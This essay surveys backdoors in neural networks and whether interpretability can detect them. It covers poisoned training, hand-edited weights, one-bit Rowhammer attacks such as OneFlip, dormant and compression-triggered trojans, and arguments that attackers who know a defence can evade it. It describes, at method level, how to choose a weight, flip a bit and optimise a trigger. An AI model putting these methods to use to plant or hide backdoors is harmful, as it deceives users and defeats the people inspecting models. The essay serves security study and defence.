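# Single-parameter backdoors in neural networks and the value of interpretability for security

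## The question and the terms it needs

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a feature the planter knows. On all other inputs, the network works as its users expect. Researchers showed in 2017 how to plant backdoors by tampering with training, and later work has reduced the tampering to a single stored number in a network that may hold millions or billions. Interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, seems a natural way to find backdoors, though its value against someone who hid one on purpose is disputed. The single-number case is a hard test of interpretability because so little of the network has been changed.

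### Parameters, neurons and class scores

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its *parameters* are the numbers, learned during training, that determine what it computes. Most are weights, which multiply incoming numbers, and the rest are biases, which are added to the result.

The smallest working unit is the *neuron*. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products, adds a bias and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's *activation*. The most popular function, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

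Suppose a neuron's inputs are the brightness of three pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its weights are 2, −1 and 0.1, and its bias is −0.3. If a photograph's pixels are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the total is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.3 = 0.8, and so is the activation. If another photograph's pixels are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, the total is −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0. The four parameters are the same both times, but the activations differ. Much of the later dispute depends on this distinction between parameters, which belong to the network alone, and activations, which also depend on the particular input.

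Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer after the first takes the activations of the previous layer as its input. The first layer takes the network's input. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) writes the computation as a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_{i−1} holds the activations of the previous layer, w_i and b_i hold the weights and biases of the current one, and φ is a function such as ReLU. In a classifier, the last layer produces a number for each category, called the *class score* (or logit), and the network's answer is the category with the largest score. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* gives an example with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, so the answer is "chicken". Another step can convert the scores into probabilities (21, 69 and 10 percent here) without changing their order.

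Even a one-layer classifier that sorts 28-by-28-pixel photographs of clothing into ten categories has 7,840 weights and 10 biases, by the same textbook's count. A language model works on the same principle but scores possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast described such networks as lists of billions of numbers that we can see, along with the intermediate calculations, without knowing what any of the numbers mean.

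### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. Gu and his co-authors asked what a dishonest supplier could do. They trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning). They added copies of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On images without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for an honestly trained network. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

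The yellow square is the *trigger*, an input feature that the attacker knows will set off the backdoor. The 90.3 percent is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants, and the 89.3 percent is the *clean accuracy*. Photographs of signs without the square are *ordinary inputs*, drawn from the distribution used to train, test or study the model. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an example of a trigger that isn't visual, a secret password that a language model reacts to.

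"Behaves normally" is a matter of degree, and average accuracy can hide changes in individual classes. In the yellow-square network, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 82.9 percent, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0 to 93.3 percent. The definition in Gu and colleagues allows for this, since it requires only that the network reach whatever accuracy the user demands on held-out test data and that it answer every triggered input differently from an honestly trained network. Checking accuracy tests only the first condition. To test the second, the user would need the trigger and a *reference copy*, a version of the model that she trusts and can compare with the one in hand.

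The same group also worked with handwritten digits, where the trigger could be a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image. A toy example shows how changing one parameter could be enough. Suppose the third pixel feeding the neuron above is such a corner pixel. While it is dark, its weight is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the activation. If that weight is changed from 0.1 to 20, the activation on the first photograph is still 0.8. When the pixel is lit, the activation jumps to 20.8, whereas with the old weight it would have been 0.9. If the neuron feeds only the "dog" score, through a weight of 0.5, that score rises from 0.3 to 10.3, above the chicken's 2.2.

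In real networks, few internal quantities are exactly zero on every ordinary input, and experiments are needed to find out whether one large change can leave everything else unchanged.

Most early backdoors, like the yellow square, came from poisoned training data. Dumford and Scheirer (2018) instead altered the weights of face-recognition networks. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited the parameters of finished networks by hand, without needing the training data, and reached attack success rates of 96 percent or more on four image tasks. Theorists borrowed from cryptography, and Quanta Magazine (2023) described a classifier whose backdoor can be triggered only with a secret key. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, inserted a backdoor by flipping one bit in a stored weight, while earlier attacks of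 this kind had needed tens or hundreds of flips. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also uses cryptography, and relies on a problem that computers are assumed unable to solve efficiently to keep its backdoor hidden.

### Tools for looking inside

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. This demanding aim makes the field attractive for security. Stephen Casper pointed out on the podcast AXRP (2023) that passing a test set does not show that a network is doing well. He thought that interpretability tools could, at least in theory, find dangerous behaviour on very unusual inputs, and gave backdoors (also called Trojans) as one example. Because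 validation had not caught the stop-sign backdoor, Gu and his co-authors had similarly concluded that people needed ways to inspect networks as they inspect software.

The available tools differ in what they take as evidence.

**Reading activations** means running the network on sample inputs, recording the activations and looking for structure in them. An analyst may check which inputs make a given neuron respond, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether some concept is present. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work uses sparse dictionary learning, which describes the activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. All of these methods depend on which inputs are sampled. A backdoor can be easy to find when the analyst has the trigger. Gu and his co-authors averaged activations over signs with and without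 the trigger, a sticker, in one of their backdoored networks, and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also locates the backdoor, as a direction in the activations of image models, and then removes it, but it starts from knowledge of how the trigger works, which a defender seldom has. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) measures how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added, and rules this out as a practical defence for the same reason.

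**Reading weights.** Weight-based analysis examines a model's parameters and needs few or no sample inputs. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tries to discover what behaviours fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of data) introduced into a publicly available language model, without seeing the fine-tuning data. The study of vision transformers also includes a simple weight-based diagnostic alongside its work on activations. The 2025 work on stealthiness gives some reason to expect this approach to work, because it found that attacks designed to be inconspicuous in the input or the activations still left marks in the parameters.

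In **trigger search**, the defender optimises over inputs to find one that sets off hidden behaviour. A small patch that makes the network classify every photograph as "speed limit" would be strong evidence of a backdoor, whatever the mechanism behind it. Hong and colleagues observe that defences for identifying backdoored networks rely heavily on reconstructing the trigger in this way. Trigger search explains little about how the network computes, so one could reasonably decline to call it interpretability, but it directly addresses what the defender wants to know.

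### The argument against interpretability as a security tool

The case for doubt has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Changing one parameter of a trained network can create a backdoor.
2. The change leaves the network's internals on ordinary inputs the same, or nearly so.
3. Interpretability infers what a network does from its internals on such inputs.
4. A security tool must hold against an attacker who knows the tool.

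Therefore interpretability is worth little as a security tool.

The argument is simplest when the original and tampered networks have identical activations on every sample the analyst uses. Let A(θ, x) be all the activations of a network with parameters θ on input x, and let S be the analyst's set of sample inputs. Suppose her method uses only the values A(θ, x) for x in S. If a tampered network θ′ has A(θ′, x) = A(θ, x) for every x in S, the method must return the same verdict on both networks. A more sophisticated analysis of these activations would not help, because they are the same for both networks. The toy neuron behaves this way when every photograph in S has a dark corner.

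If the internals are only nearly the same, a sensitive tool might detect the difference. But an attacker who knows what the tool measures can look for a change whose side effects are too small for it to detect, or that affects only things it doesn't measure.

Each premise has some support. The claim that one parameter can suffice is experimental, and the one-bit result of Li and colleagues on image classifiers supports it most directly.

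The claim about internals is stronger than the definition of a backdoor, which requires only that outputs on ordinary inputs stay almost unchanged. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different activations. Changing one weight is a much smaller intervention than training on poisoned data, which may shift weights throughout the network. In a feedforward network, everything computed before that weight is used stays exactly the same, and later computations can change only through the one product that includes the weight.

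Work within the field supports the premise about what interpretability infers from, as a description of practice. *Watch the Weights* states that unknown backdoors escape methods built on substitute datasets, "no matter how large and diverse they are". *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, raises the related worry that decomposing activations in isolation probably yields patterns in the activations, which may not be the features that the network's own computation uses. In the discussion below the post, its defenders agreed that this argument is not conclusive. The premise closely fits methods that read activations but fits weight-based analysis and trigger search much less well, so extending the conclusion to those tools requires a further reason to think they fail.

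The requirement about an informed attacker is standard in cryptography, where a cipher must remain safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Hong and his co-authors apply the same thinking to networks. They expect no complete defence against hand-edited backdoors, because an attacker who knows a defence can adapt the editing to it, and they compare the defender's task to automatically removing malicious fragments from compiled software. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* addresses the same difficulty theoretically. It argues that an unconstrained adversary always wins, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Real attackers vary considerably in what they know and can change. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* finds a similar weakness in the claims made for earlier attacks, which showed stealth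 only by ad hoc measures or against particular defences.

The conclusion is about security, meaning protection against someone trying to evade the tool. A method could be of little use for security and still be good at finding faults that nobody planted.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. *Reflections on Trusting Trust and AI* goes back to 1984, when the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create. Because no one writes a neural network's parameters line by line, the post concludes that security requires mechanistic interpretability.

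## What counts as a backdoor made by one parameter

People use "a small change to the network" to mean at least five different things, from flipping one bit to slightly adjusting every weight. A result about one kind of change often doesn't apply to the others, so the claim that changing one parameter can create a backdoor needs a definition of the change involved. It also needs a way to tell whether the edit created the backdoor, since some input patterns fool networks that nobody has tampered with.

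### Five kinds of small change

In language models of several billion parameters, a layer commonly has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons. Its weights form a matrix with one row for each neuron and about 16.8 million entries.

| Change | Weights that differ | What the attacker has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | a position |
| One weight | 1 | a position and a new value |
| One neuron | up to 4,096 | a new row of the matrix |
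| Rank-one edit | up to 16.8 million | two lists of 4,096 numbers |
| Small change to every weight | 16.8 million | 16.8 million small numbers |

For a rank-one edit, the attacker chooses two lists of numbers, multiplies each entry of one by each entry of the other, and adds the products to a layer's weight matrix. The layer then adds the second list to its output, scaled by how closely its input matches the first. If the first list matches the trigger and the second pushes the output towards the attacker's class, the edit has the basic form of a backdoor. A one-neuron edit is a rank-one edit whose second list has only one non-zero entry, and in a one-weight edit both lists do. A flipped bit changes only one weight, so it is also a rank-one edit, while a small change to every weight usually has a much higher rank.

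A method described as "rank one" can still train many parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient way to fine-tune language models, trains low-rank edits to many matrices at once. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out that even at rank one, its smallest setting, LoRA trains at least 3 million parameters for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

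### Few changes and small changes

Flipping one bit of one weight can change its value by a tiny or an enormous amount. A weight often takes up 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The number 0.75 is stored as 1.5 × 2⁻¹. Flipping its lowest exponent bit gives 1.5 × 2⁰, which is 1.5. Flipping its highest exponent bit gives 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, or about 2.55 × 10³⁸. Flipping its lowest fraction bit changes it by only about 0.00000006. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of attacks that flip bits in computer memory, warns that one stray flip in an exponent can change a weight by orders of magnitude and ruin the model. If the weight is instead stored as an 8-bit integer, one flip can move it by at most about half its range.

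At the opposite extreme, an attacker can change every weight very slightly. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020) took trained networks and trained them further on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, keeping every weight within a fixed distance ε of its original value. For image classifiers, the trigger was a blacked-out five-by-five-pixel square in the lower right corner, and the attack aimed to have triggered images classified as "dog". In ResNet-20, a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories, the attack success rate was 18 percent at ε = 0.002, 90.6 percent at ε = 0.005 and 99.8 percent at ε = 0.01.

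The edits lowered clean accuracy from 91.5 percent to 87.3 at ε = 0.005 and to 89.8 at ε = 0.01, so the looser limit made the backdoor both more effective and harder to notice. Garg and colleagues suggest that when the parameters can change only slightly, the network loses some clean accuracy to fit the backdoor, and that a looser limit lets it fit the backdoor and stay accurate. A 56-layer network was easier to attack, reaching a success rate of 99.9 percent at ε = 0.005 while losing 1.3 points of clean accuracy. The method also worked on a text classifier for film reviews. When the trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of a review, the success rate was 92.5 percent at ε = 0.01.

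Potentially every weight in these networks moved, but none moved far. The one-bit attack of Li and colleagues moves a single weight much further. Which change is smaller depends on the measure. If a million weights each move by 0.001, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares) is 1. Raising one weight from 0.75 to 1.5 gives a length of 0.75, so the one-weight edit is smaller by that measure, even though it moves its weight 750 times as far as the other edit moves any weight.

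### How small a change can be

There is now a partial theory of the least change that will do. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the shortest edit to one layer that produces a chosen change in the network's output. For a single input the result is easy to state. Let z be the list of activations entering the layer, and let m be the change in the layer's output that would make the network give the attacker's answer. The shortest edit is

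ΔW = m zᵀ / ‖z‖²,

and its length is ‖m‖ / ‖z‖, where ‖ ‖ stands for Euclidean length. This is a rank-one edit. When the attacker wants to change the answers on k inputs, the rank of the shortest edit is at most k, and it is lower still if the activations entering the layer vary in only a few directions.

An attacker may also want the layer's output to stay exactly the same on a set of ordinary inputs. The edit can then use only z⊥, the part of z at right angles to all their activations, and the formula gives a length of ‖m‖ / ‖z⊥‖. The more closely the trigger's activations resemble ordinary ones, the longer the edit has to be. If the ordinary activations cover every direction, no exact solution exists, and the attacker has to accept some side effects. The dark corner pixel in the earlier toy example is the ideal case, because lighting it adds a direction that no ordinary input uses.

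The exact formula assumes that the layers after the edited one can be run backwards, at least locally. This fails where ReLU turns a negative number into 0 or pooling summarises several numbers as one. The formula then gives, at best, an edit that works but isn't the shortest. In a small test that met the formula's assumptions, Evans and Tanner trained a five-layer network, one layer at a time, to change its answer on a single input. Consistent with the formula, every successful edit was longer than the calculated minimum, although one came close, at 0.110 against 0.104.

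A second theorem drops the invertibility assumption and allows changes in any layers. Let γ be the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival on some input, and let L be a bound on how fast the class scores can move as the parameters move. A change Δθ to the parameters can alter the answer only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖.

In one image classifier, the lead on a sample picture was 2.55 and the estimate of L was about 564, so any parameter change shorter than about 0.0032 should not change the classifier's answer for that picture. Deleting up to 10 percent of the weights stayed within this limit, and the answer did not change until 17 percent were deleted. The limit is not a strict guarantee, because L was estimated only at the original parameters, while the theorem needs a value that holds everywhere between the original parameters and the new ones.

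Neither theorem depends on how many weights an edit changes. In that example, an edit that raises one weight by 0.75 is more than 200 times the safe length, so the bound does not rule out a one-parameter backdoor. Concentrating a given effect in one weight usually takes a longer edit than spreading it across many. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1 when the trigger is present, and its total must rise by 5. Adding 0.05 to every weight does this with an edit of length 0.5, while changing only one weight takes an edit of length 5. An attacker who can change only one weight therefore needs a large change or an input that is very active when the trigger is present.

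### When the edit decides the outcome

Suppose a neuron feeds into the score of the attacker's target class through a weight of 0.75, and the attacker raises this weight to 1.5. The neuron's activation is 0.1 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the trigger is present. On an ordinary input, its contribution to the target score rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which will seldom change the answer. On a triggered input, the contribution rises from 7.5 to 15.

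Whether that matters depends on how far the target class trails the leading class when the neuron's contribution is left out. Suppose it trails by 12. The old contribution of 7.5 leaves the target 4.5 short, the new one of 15 puts it 3 ahead, and the edit has created a backdoor. If the target trails by 20, the trigger fails with either weight. If it trails by only 5, the old contribution was already enough, and the trigger would have fooled the original network. The edit decides the outcome only when the gap is between 7.5 and 15. In general, for a weight that rises from w to w′, an activation a and a gap g, the condition is

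w · a < g < w′ · a.

The same inequality shows why a bigger edit is not always better. With the weight at 2.55 × 10³⁸, the contribution on ordinary inputs would be about 10³⁷, and the network would choose the target class for almost every input. If the target trails by 5 on a typical ordinary input, the weight has to stay below 50 to keep that input's classification unchanged. This attacker has a wide range of workable weights because the neuron responds a hundred times more strongly to the trigger than to anything else. The range would be much narrower if the activations were 5 on ordinary inputs and 10 on the trigger.

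The case with a gap of 5 is an *adversarial example*, an input designed to make an unmodified network give a wrong answer. From outside, it looks like a triggered input, because in both cases someone adds a pattern and the network gives the attacker's chosen answer. Running the triggered inputs through the unedited model distinguishes the two. If the trigger fails there but works after the edit, the edit created the backdoor. If the trigger works on 60 percent of inputs before the edit and 95 percent after, the edit accounts for only 35 percentage points.

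This check is especially important when the attacker designs the trigger around neurons the network already has. *Aegis* (2023), for example, describes an attack that picks the neurons with the greatest influence on the target class and then generates a trigger to activate them. Such a trigger might produce much of the effect without any edit, so a success rate measured only on the edited model is little evidence of what the edit added. Garg and colleagues' image trigger passes the test. They put its success rate before any edit at about 10 percent, the rate of random guessing among ten classes.

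A researcher who planted the backdoor can run this comparison, but a defender usually lacks both the reference copy and the trigger.

### How much one number can carry

An attacker who changes one weight in a model with 7 billion weights needs about 33 bits to specify which weight to change and 32 bits for its new value. The total is about 65 bits, roughly eight typed characters. Flipping a single bit of one weight takes about 38 bits to specify. A one-weight edit can therefore turn a given network into at most about 2⁶⁵ different networks, and the attacker has to find one among them that does what he wants.

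Suppose an attacker wants a model to give a randomly chosen yes-or-no answer to each of 1,000 new questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, so the chance that any network he can reach by changing one parameter matches his list is at most 2⁶⁵ divided by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But he may be able to make an image classifier answer "dog" too readily, because the network already has that class and the features that feed it. A one-parameter edit can redirect what the network already computes, which may be all an attacker needs, but it can't supply a complex new behaviour.

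The number of bits matters here because, in pure mathematics, one parameter can hold any amount of data. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) shows how to pack an entire dataset into the digits of a single real number and unpack it with a special function. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (Jin and Yuan, 2024) notes that a similar construction is a form of encoding and needs hundreds or even thousands of decimal places. A stored weight has 32 bits or fewer, and an ordinary network contains no function for unpacking them.

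Morris and colleagues' experiments suggest how much a few bits can improve a model's performance when they build on existing abilities. They trained a language model of 7.6 billion parameters by adjusting only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent when all the parameters were trained. Training on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Morris and colleagues propose that this is because worked solutions make the model absorb a lot of detail, while rewards only indicate which of its own attempts to favour. Adjusting a single number still added about 4 points on a set of school-level word problems, but this changed many weights, because the method spreads each trained number over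 them through fixed matrices.

### Models prepared in advance

The limit applies to what the edit adds. It does not apply to what someone put into the network beforehand. Imagine a network with a second branch whose output, before it reaches the class scores, passes through a gate weight g:

output = normal(x) + g · hidden(x).

While g is 0, the hidden branch has no effect on the network's output, whether or not the input contains the trigger. Setting g to 1 turns on the whole branch but adds nothing to it. The branch may already contain millions of parameters and a behaviour of any complexity.

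Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022), in *Dormant Neural Trojans*, trained networks that work on this principle, though without a separate branch. The networks ignore the trigger, a small square in the corner of the image, until a secret change called the "weight key" is added to their weights. For handwritten digits, the key changed a single weight. The trigger succeeded on 13.0 percent of images before the change and 100 percent after it, while clean accuracy fell from 99.07 to 99.01 percent. For traffic signs and small photographs, the key changed five weights. The trigger's success rate rose from 0.8 to 99.9 percent on the signs and from 8.7 to 98.4 percent on the photographs.

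Fu and colleagues also prove that for any non-zero change to a middle layer, there is a network that behaves normally without the change and has a backdoor with it. The theorem covers fully connected networks with more than four hidden layers, so it doesn't apply to the three-layer network used for the digits, where the evidence is experimental. They also ran Neural Cleanse, a trigger-search tool, on 50 of the digit networks before adding the key. At the usual threshold it missed 90 percent of them, but this is less of a failure than it sounds because the networks had no working trigger yet.

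*One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) describes a related two-stage attack, in which the attacker trains a model so that flipping very few bits later makes it malicious. The later change can also come from the user. Evans and Tanner trained image classifiers whose backdoor activates when someone compresses the model to save memory. In one of them, reducing the last layer from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the trigger's success rate from 10.1 to 96.2 percent and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. The effect was less clear-cut in Phi-2, a small language model, where the trigger already worked 45.5 percent of the time before compression. Compression raised that to 86.0 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 84.0 to 77.5 percent.

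Trying the trigger before and after the edit cannot by itself establish that one parameter contains the backdoor, because a model that the attacker prepared during training also passes this test. One also has to know where the starting model came from. If its maker trained it honestly, a successful edit shows that ordinary networks can be backdoored by changing one parameter. If the attacker prepared the model, the edit shows only that the last step of a longer attack can be very small, and the attacker needs control of training as well as later access to the weights.

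### Random changes and chosen changes

A common objection is that neural networks tolerate small changes far better than programs do. Flipping one bit in a program will probably crash it, the argument goes, but deleting some random weights from a language model has little effect. If so, concerns from computer security may not apply to neural networks.

Random changes to a network's parameters usually do little damage, but an attacker can choose which ones to change. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) tested 48 image classifiers, and for many of them even 100,000 random flips of sign bits did not consistently reduce accuracy. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million, whereas 100 random flips lowered it by less than 1 percent. Language models are vulnerable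 too. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3 percent to 0 with three flips.

Both findings can be true because harmful bits are rare. If one bit in a million is critical, a network with 93 million bits has 93 critical ones. A hundred random flips have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting any of them, but an attacker who can rank the bits can target the critical ones directly.

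The harm from even a random bit flip depends on where it lands. Many deployed models store most weights in 8 bits and keep a few numbers, such as biases, at higher precision. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped single random bits in an image classifier. The median loss of accuracy was 0 points for flips in the 8-bit weights and 75 points for flips in the higher-precision numbers. They saw a similar difference in four language models. In the six smaller networks they measured, 8-bit weights held between 90.3 and 99.8 percent of the parameter bits, so an average over all positions mostly reflects the harmless ones.

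All these experiments measured damage, which is easier to cause than a backdoor. A large disturbance is enough to ruin a model, but a backdoor must disturb it only on triggered inputs. The experiments show that a model that tolerates random changes isn't necessarily safe from deliberately chosen ones, but they don't establish how often a suitable position for a one-weight backdoor exists.

Programs are also more robust than the objection implies. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, then ran each program's tests. On average, 36.8 percent of the mutated programs still passed every test, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2 percent. The paper concludes that this robustness is an inherent property of software, and *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reaches the same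 conclusion for Java. These mutations altered whole statements or instructions, so the figures are not directly comparable with bit flips in a network. Networks may well be more tolerant than programs, but the difference is much smaller than the objection supposes.

A changed program can also pass every test and still behave differently from the original. Schulte and colleagues give two short programs that both return the smallest of three numbers. One compares the three, and the other sorts the whole list and returns its first entry. They agree on every list the specification allows, but can differ on a list of four. An attacker who edits a network can exploit such differences, because the more ways the network can change without affecting its test results, the more edits he can make that ordinary testing will not reveal.

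## One-bit backdoors in image classifiers

Image classifiers provide the most direct evidence that changing one weight can be enough to create a backdoor. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers reduced the number of bit flips needed to backdoor a trained classifier from several hundred to one. Some of the one-bit attacks worked on ordinary public models that nobody had prepared for the attack.

### From hundreds of bits to one

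In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on a classifier already in use. They attacked ResNet-18, a popular image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They optimised a patch covering about a tenth of the image to strongly activate selected neurons just before the last layer, then adjusted the weights leading from those neurons to the target class. With 84 of 88 million bits changed, the model assigned 92 percent of test images with the patch to the target class, but its accuracy on images without the patch fell from 91.9 to 82.3 percent. Keeping that accuracy at 89 percent required changing 413 bits.

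Hong and colleagues set the precedent for inserting a backdoor without any training. They edited the weights by hand, relying on the fact that a trained network contains neurons whose removal hardly affects its accuracy. In each layer, they picked the 3 to 10 percent of neurons whose activations differed most between clean and triggered images, and raised the weights feeding these neurons until the two sets of activations barely overlapped. They then strengthened the path from these neurons to the target class. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 points.

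Their attacker is a supplier who can rewrite any weight, so he has no reason to limit the number of changes, but someone attacking a model as it runs on another person's machine does. Most of the later attacks use Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which rapid, repeated access to some rows of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Realistic Backdoor Injection Attacks on DNNs using Rowhammer*, found that only 0.036 percent of the cells in 128 megabytes of memory would flip. The attacker has to find a block of memory where the cells that flip are in the same positions as the bits he wants to change. They estimate that such a block almost certainly exists if he needs to flip one particular bit in it, but that the chance is 3 percent for two bits and 0.003 percent for three.

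Tol and colleagues therefore limited themselves to one bit flip per block. They put a backdoor into a ResNet-20 by flipping 10 of its 2.2 million bits on real hardware. The attack succeeded 94 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 91 percent. ProFlip, another attack from 2021, needed 12 flips, according to *ROBBIN*.

*One-bit Flip is All You Need* had already described an attack in 2023 that in some cases needed only one bit flip, but it requires the attacker to take part in training. Li and colleagues also point out that the attack makes the network misclassify only one specific image, so it isn't a backdoor. They present their own attack, OneFlip, as the first one-bit backdoor.

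### The weight first, then the trigger

OneFlip changes a weight in the last layer. Each weight there connects one neuron to one class score, so raising it directly changes that score and no other. Li and colleagues first tested whether such edits were feasible on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They set each last-layer weight in turn to values from 1 to 40 and measured the loss of clean accuracy. They then raised the activation feeding that weight to 2, to imitate a trigger, and measured how many test images switched to the weight's class. Many weights could be raised to any value up to 30 with a high success rate and little loss of accuracy, but far fewer could be raised to 40.

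The attacker can add 15 to the target score with a weight of 10 and an activation of 1.5, or with a weight of 1.5 and an activation of 10. He would prefer the large weight, because a large activation also feeds into every other class score and usually requires a more visible trigger. But he can't get a weight of 10 by flipping one bit. Weights in trained networks mostly lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the highest exponent bit usually makes the weight far too large, and flipping any other bit leaves it below 2. He therefore has to use a weight between 1 and 2 and a trigger that produces a large activation.

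Many earlier attacks started with a fixed trigger and searched for bits that would make the network respond to it. With only one weight to change, a pattern chosen in advance may not activate the neuron whose output that weight multiplies, so Li and colleagues' OneFlip picks the weight first and then optimises a pattern that activates that neuron as strongly as possible. The changed weight also has to be clearly larger than the same neuron's weights to other classes. If the activation is 10, a weight of 1.5 adds 15 to the target class's score, while a weight of 0.3 adds only 3 to another class's.

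The code Li and colleagues released with the paper includes an example for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Flipping one bit raises a last-layer weight from about 0.107 to 1.707. Clean accuracy falls from 86.43 to 86.40 percent, and the trigger works on every test image.

### Results on four sets of images

Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Three of the four networks are convolutional, meaning they apply small filters across the image. The fourth, ViT-B-16, is a vision transformer, which uses an architecture originally developed for language. The table gives accuracy lost in percentage points and all other figures as percentages.

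| Images | Network | Clean accuracy before the flip | Accuracy lost | Success after the flip | Success of the same triggers before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45 | 0.01 | 99.96 | 14.26 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 90.85 | 0.16 | 99.35 | 4.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96 | 0.05 | 99.93 | 1.36 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | 81.07 | 0.003 | 99.33 | 0.65 |

On average, the trigger succeeded on 99.6 percent of images, and clean accuracy fell by 0.06 percentage points. Li and colleagues also adapted TBT, a competing attack, to the same full-precision networks, whose weights are 32-bit numbers. The adapted version needed more than 2,000 bit flips in each network and reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 4.8 points. TBT might do better if it were adapted by someone without a competing method.

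The vulnerability does not seem to be limited to weak classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network in the table is not very accurate, but a ResNet-18 variant with 94.46 percent accuracy was just as vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 99.93 percent and an accuracy loss of 0.01 points.

The ImageNet results are especially useful because Li and colleagues didn't train the networks they attacked, so they couldn't have hidden a backdoor in them during training. They downloaded the networks from PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Besides the vision transformer, they attacked PyTorch's ResNet-18, where the trigger succeeded on 99.84 percent of images and accuracy fell by 0.06 percentage points.

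The averages cover only the pairs of weight and trigger that the attacker selects. He is assumed to have 1,024 clean images, and he keeps only pairs that lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percent and succeed on all of these images. The averages fairly measure what an attacker can do, since he is free to choose, but they do not show how often an arbitrary weight would work.

Li and colleagues counted the weights that had a bit suitable for flipping. They found 789 among the 5,120 last-layer weights of the CIFAR-10 network and 57,574 among the 768,000 of the ImageNet transformer, with at least 27 for every class in all four networks. They made these counts before testing for accuracy and success, so the number of usable weights is smaller. Still, the reported results are averages over all target classes, which suggests that an attacker can usually choose the target class.

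### Models with smaller numbers

OneFlip exploits the way 32-bit numbers are stored. Flipping one bit can multiply a weight by 16, as it does in the released example. *Quantized* models store their weights as small integers, so a single flip can't change a weight as drastically, and one might expect these models to be safer.

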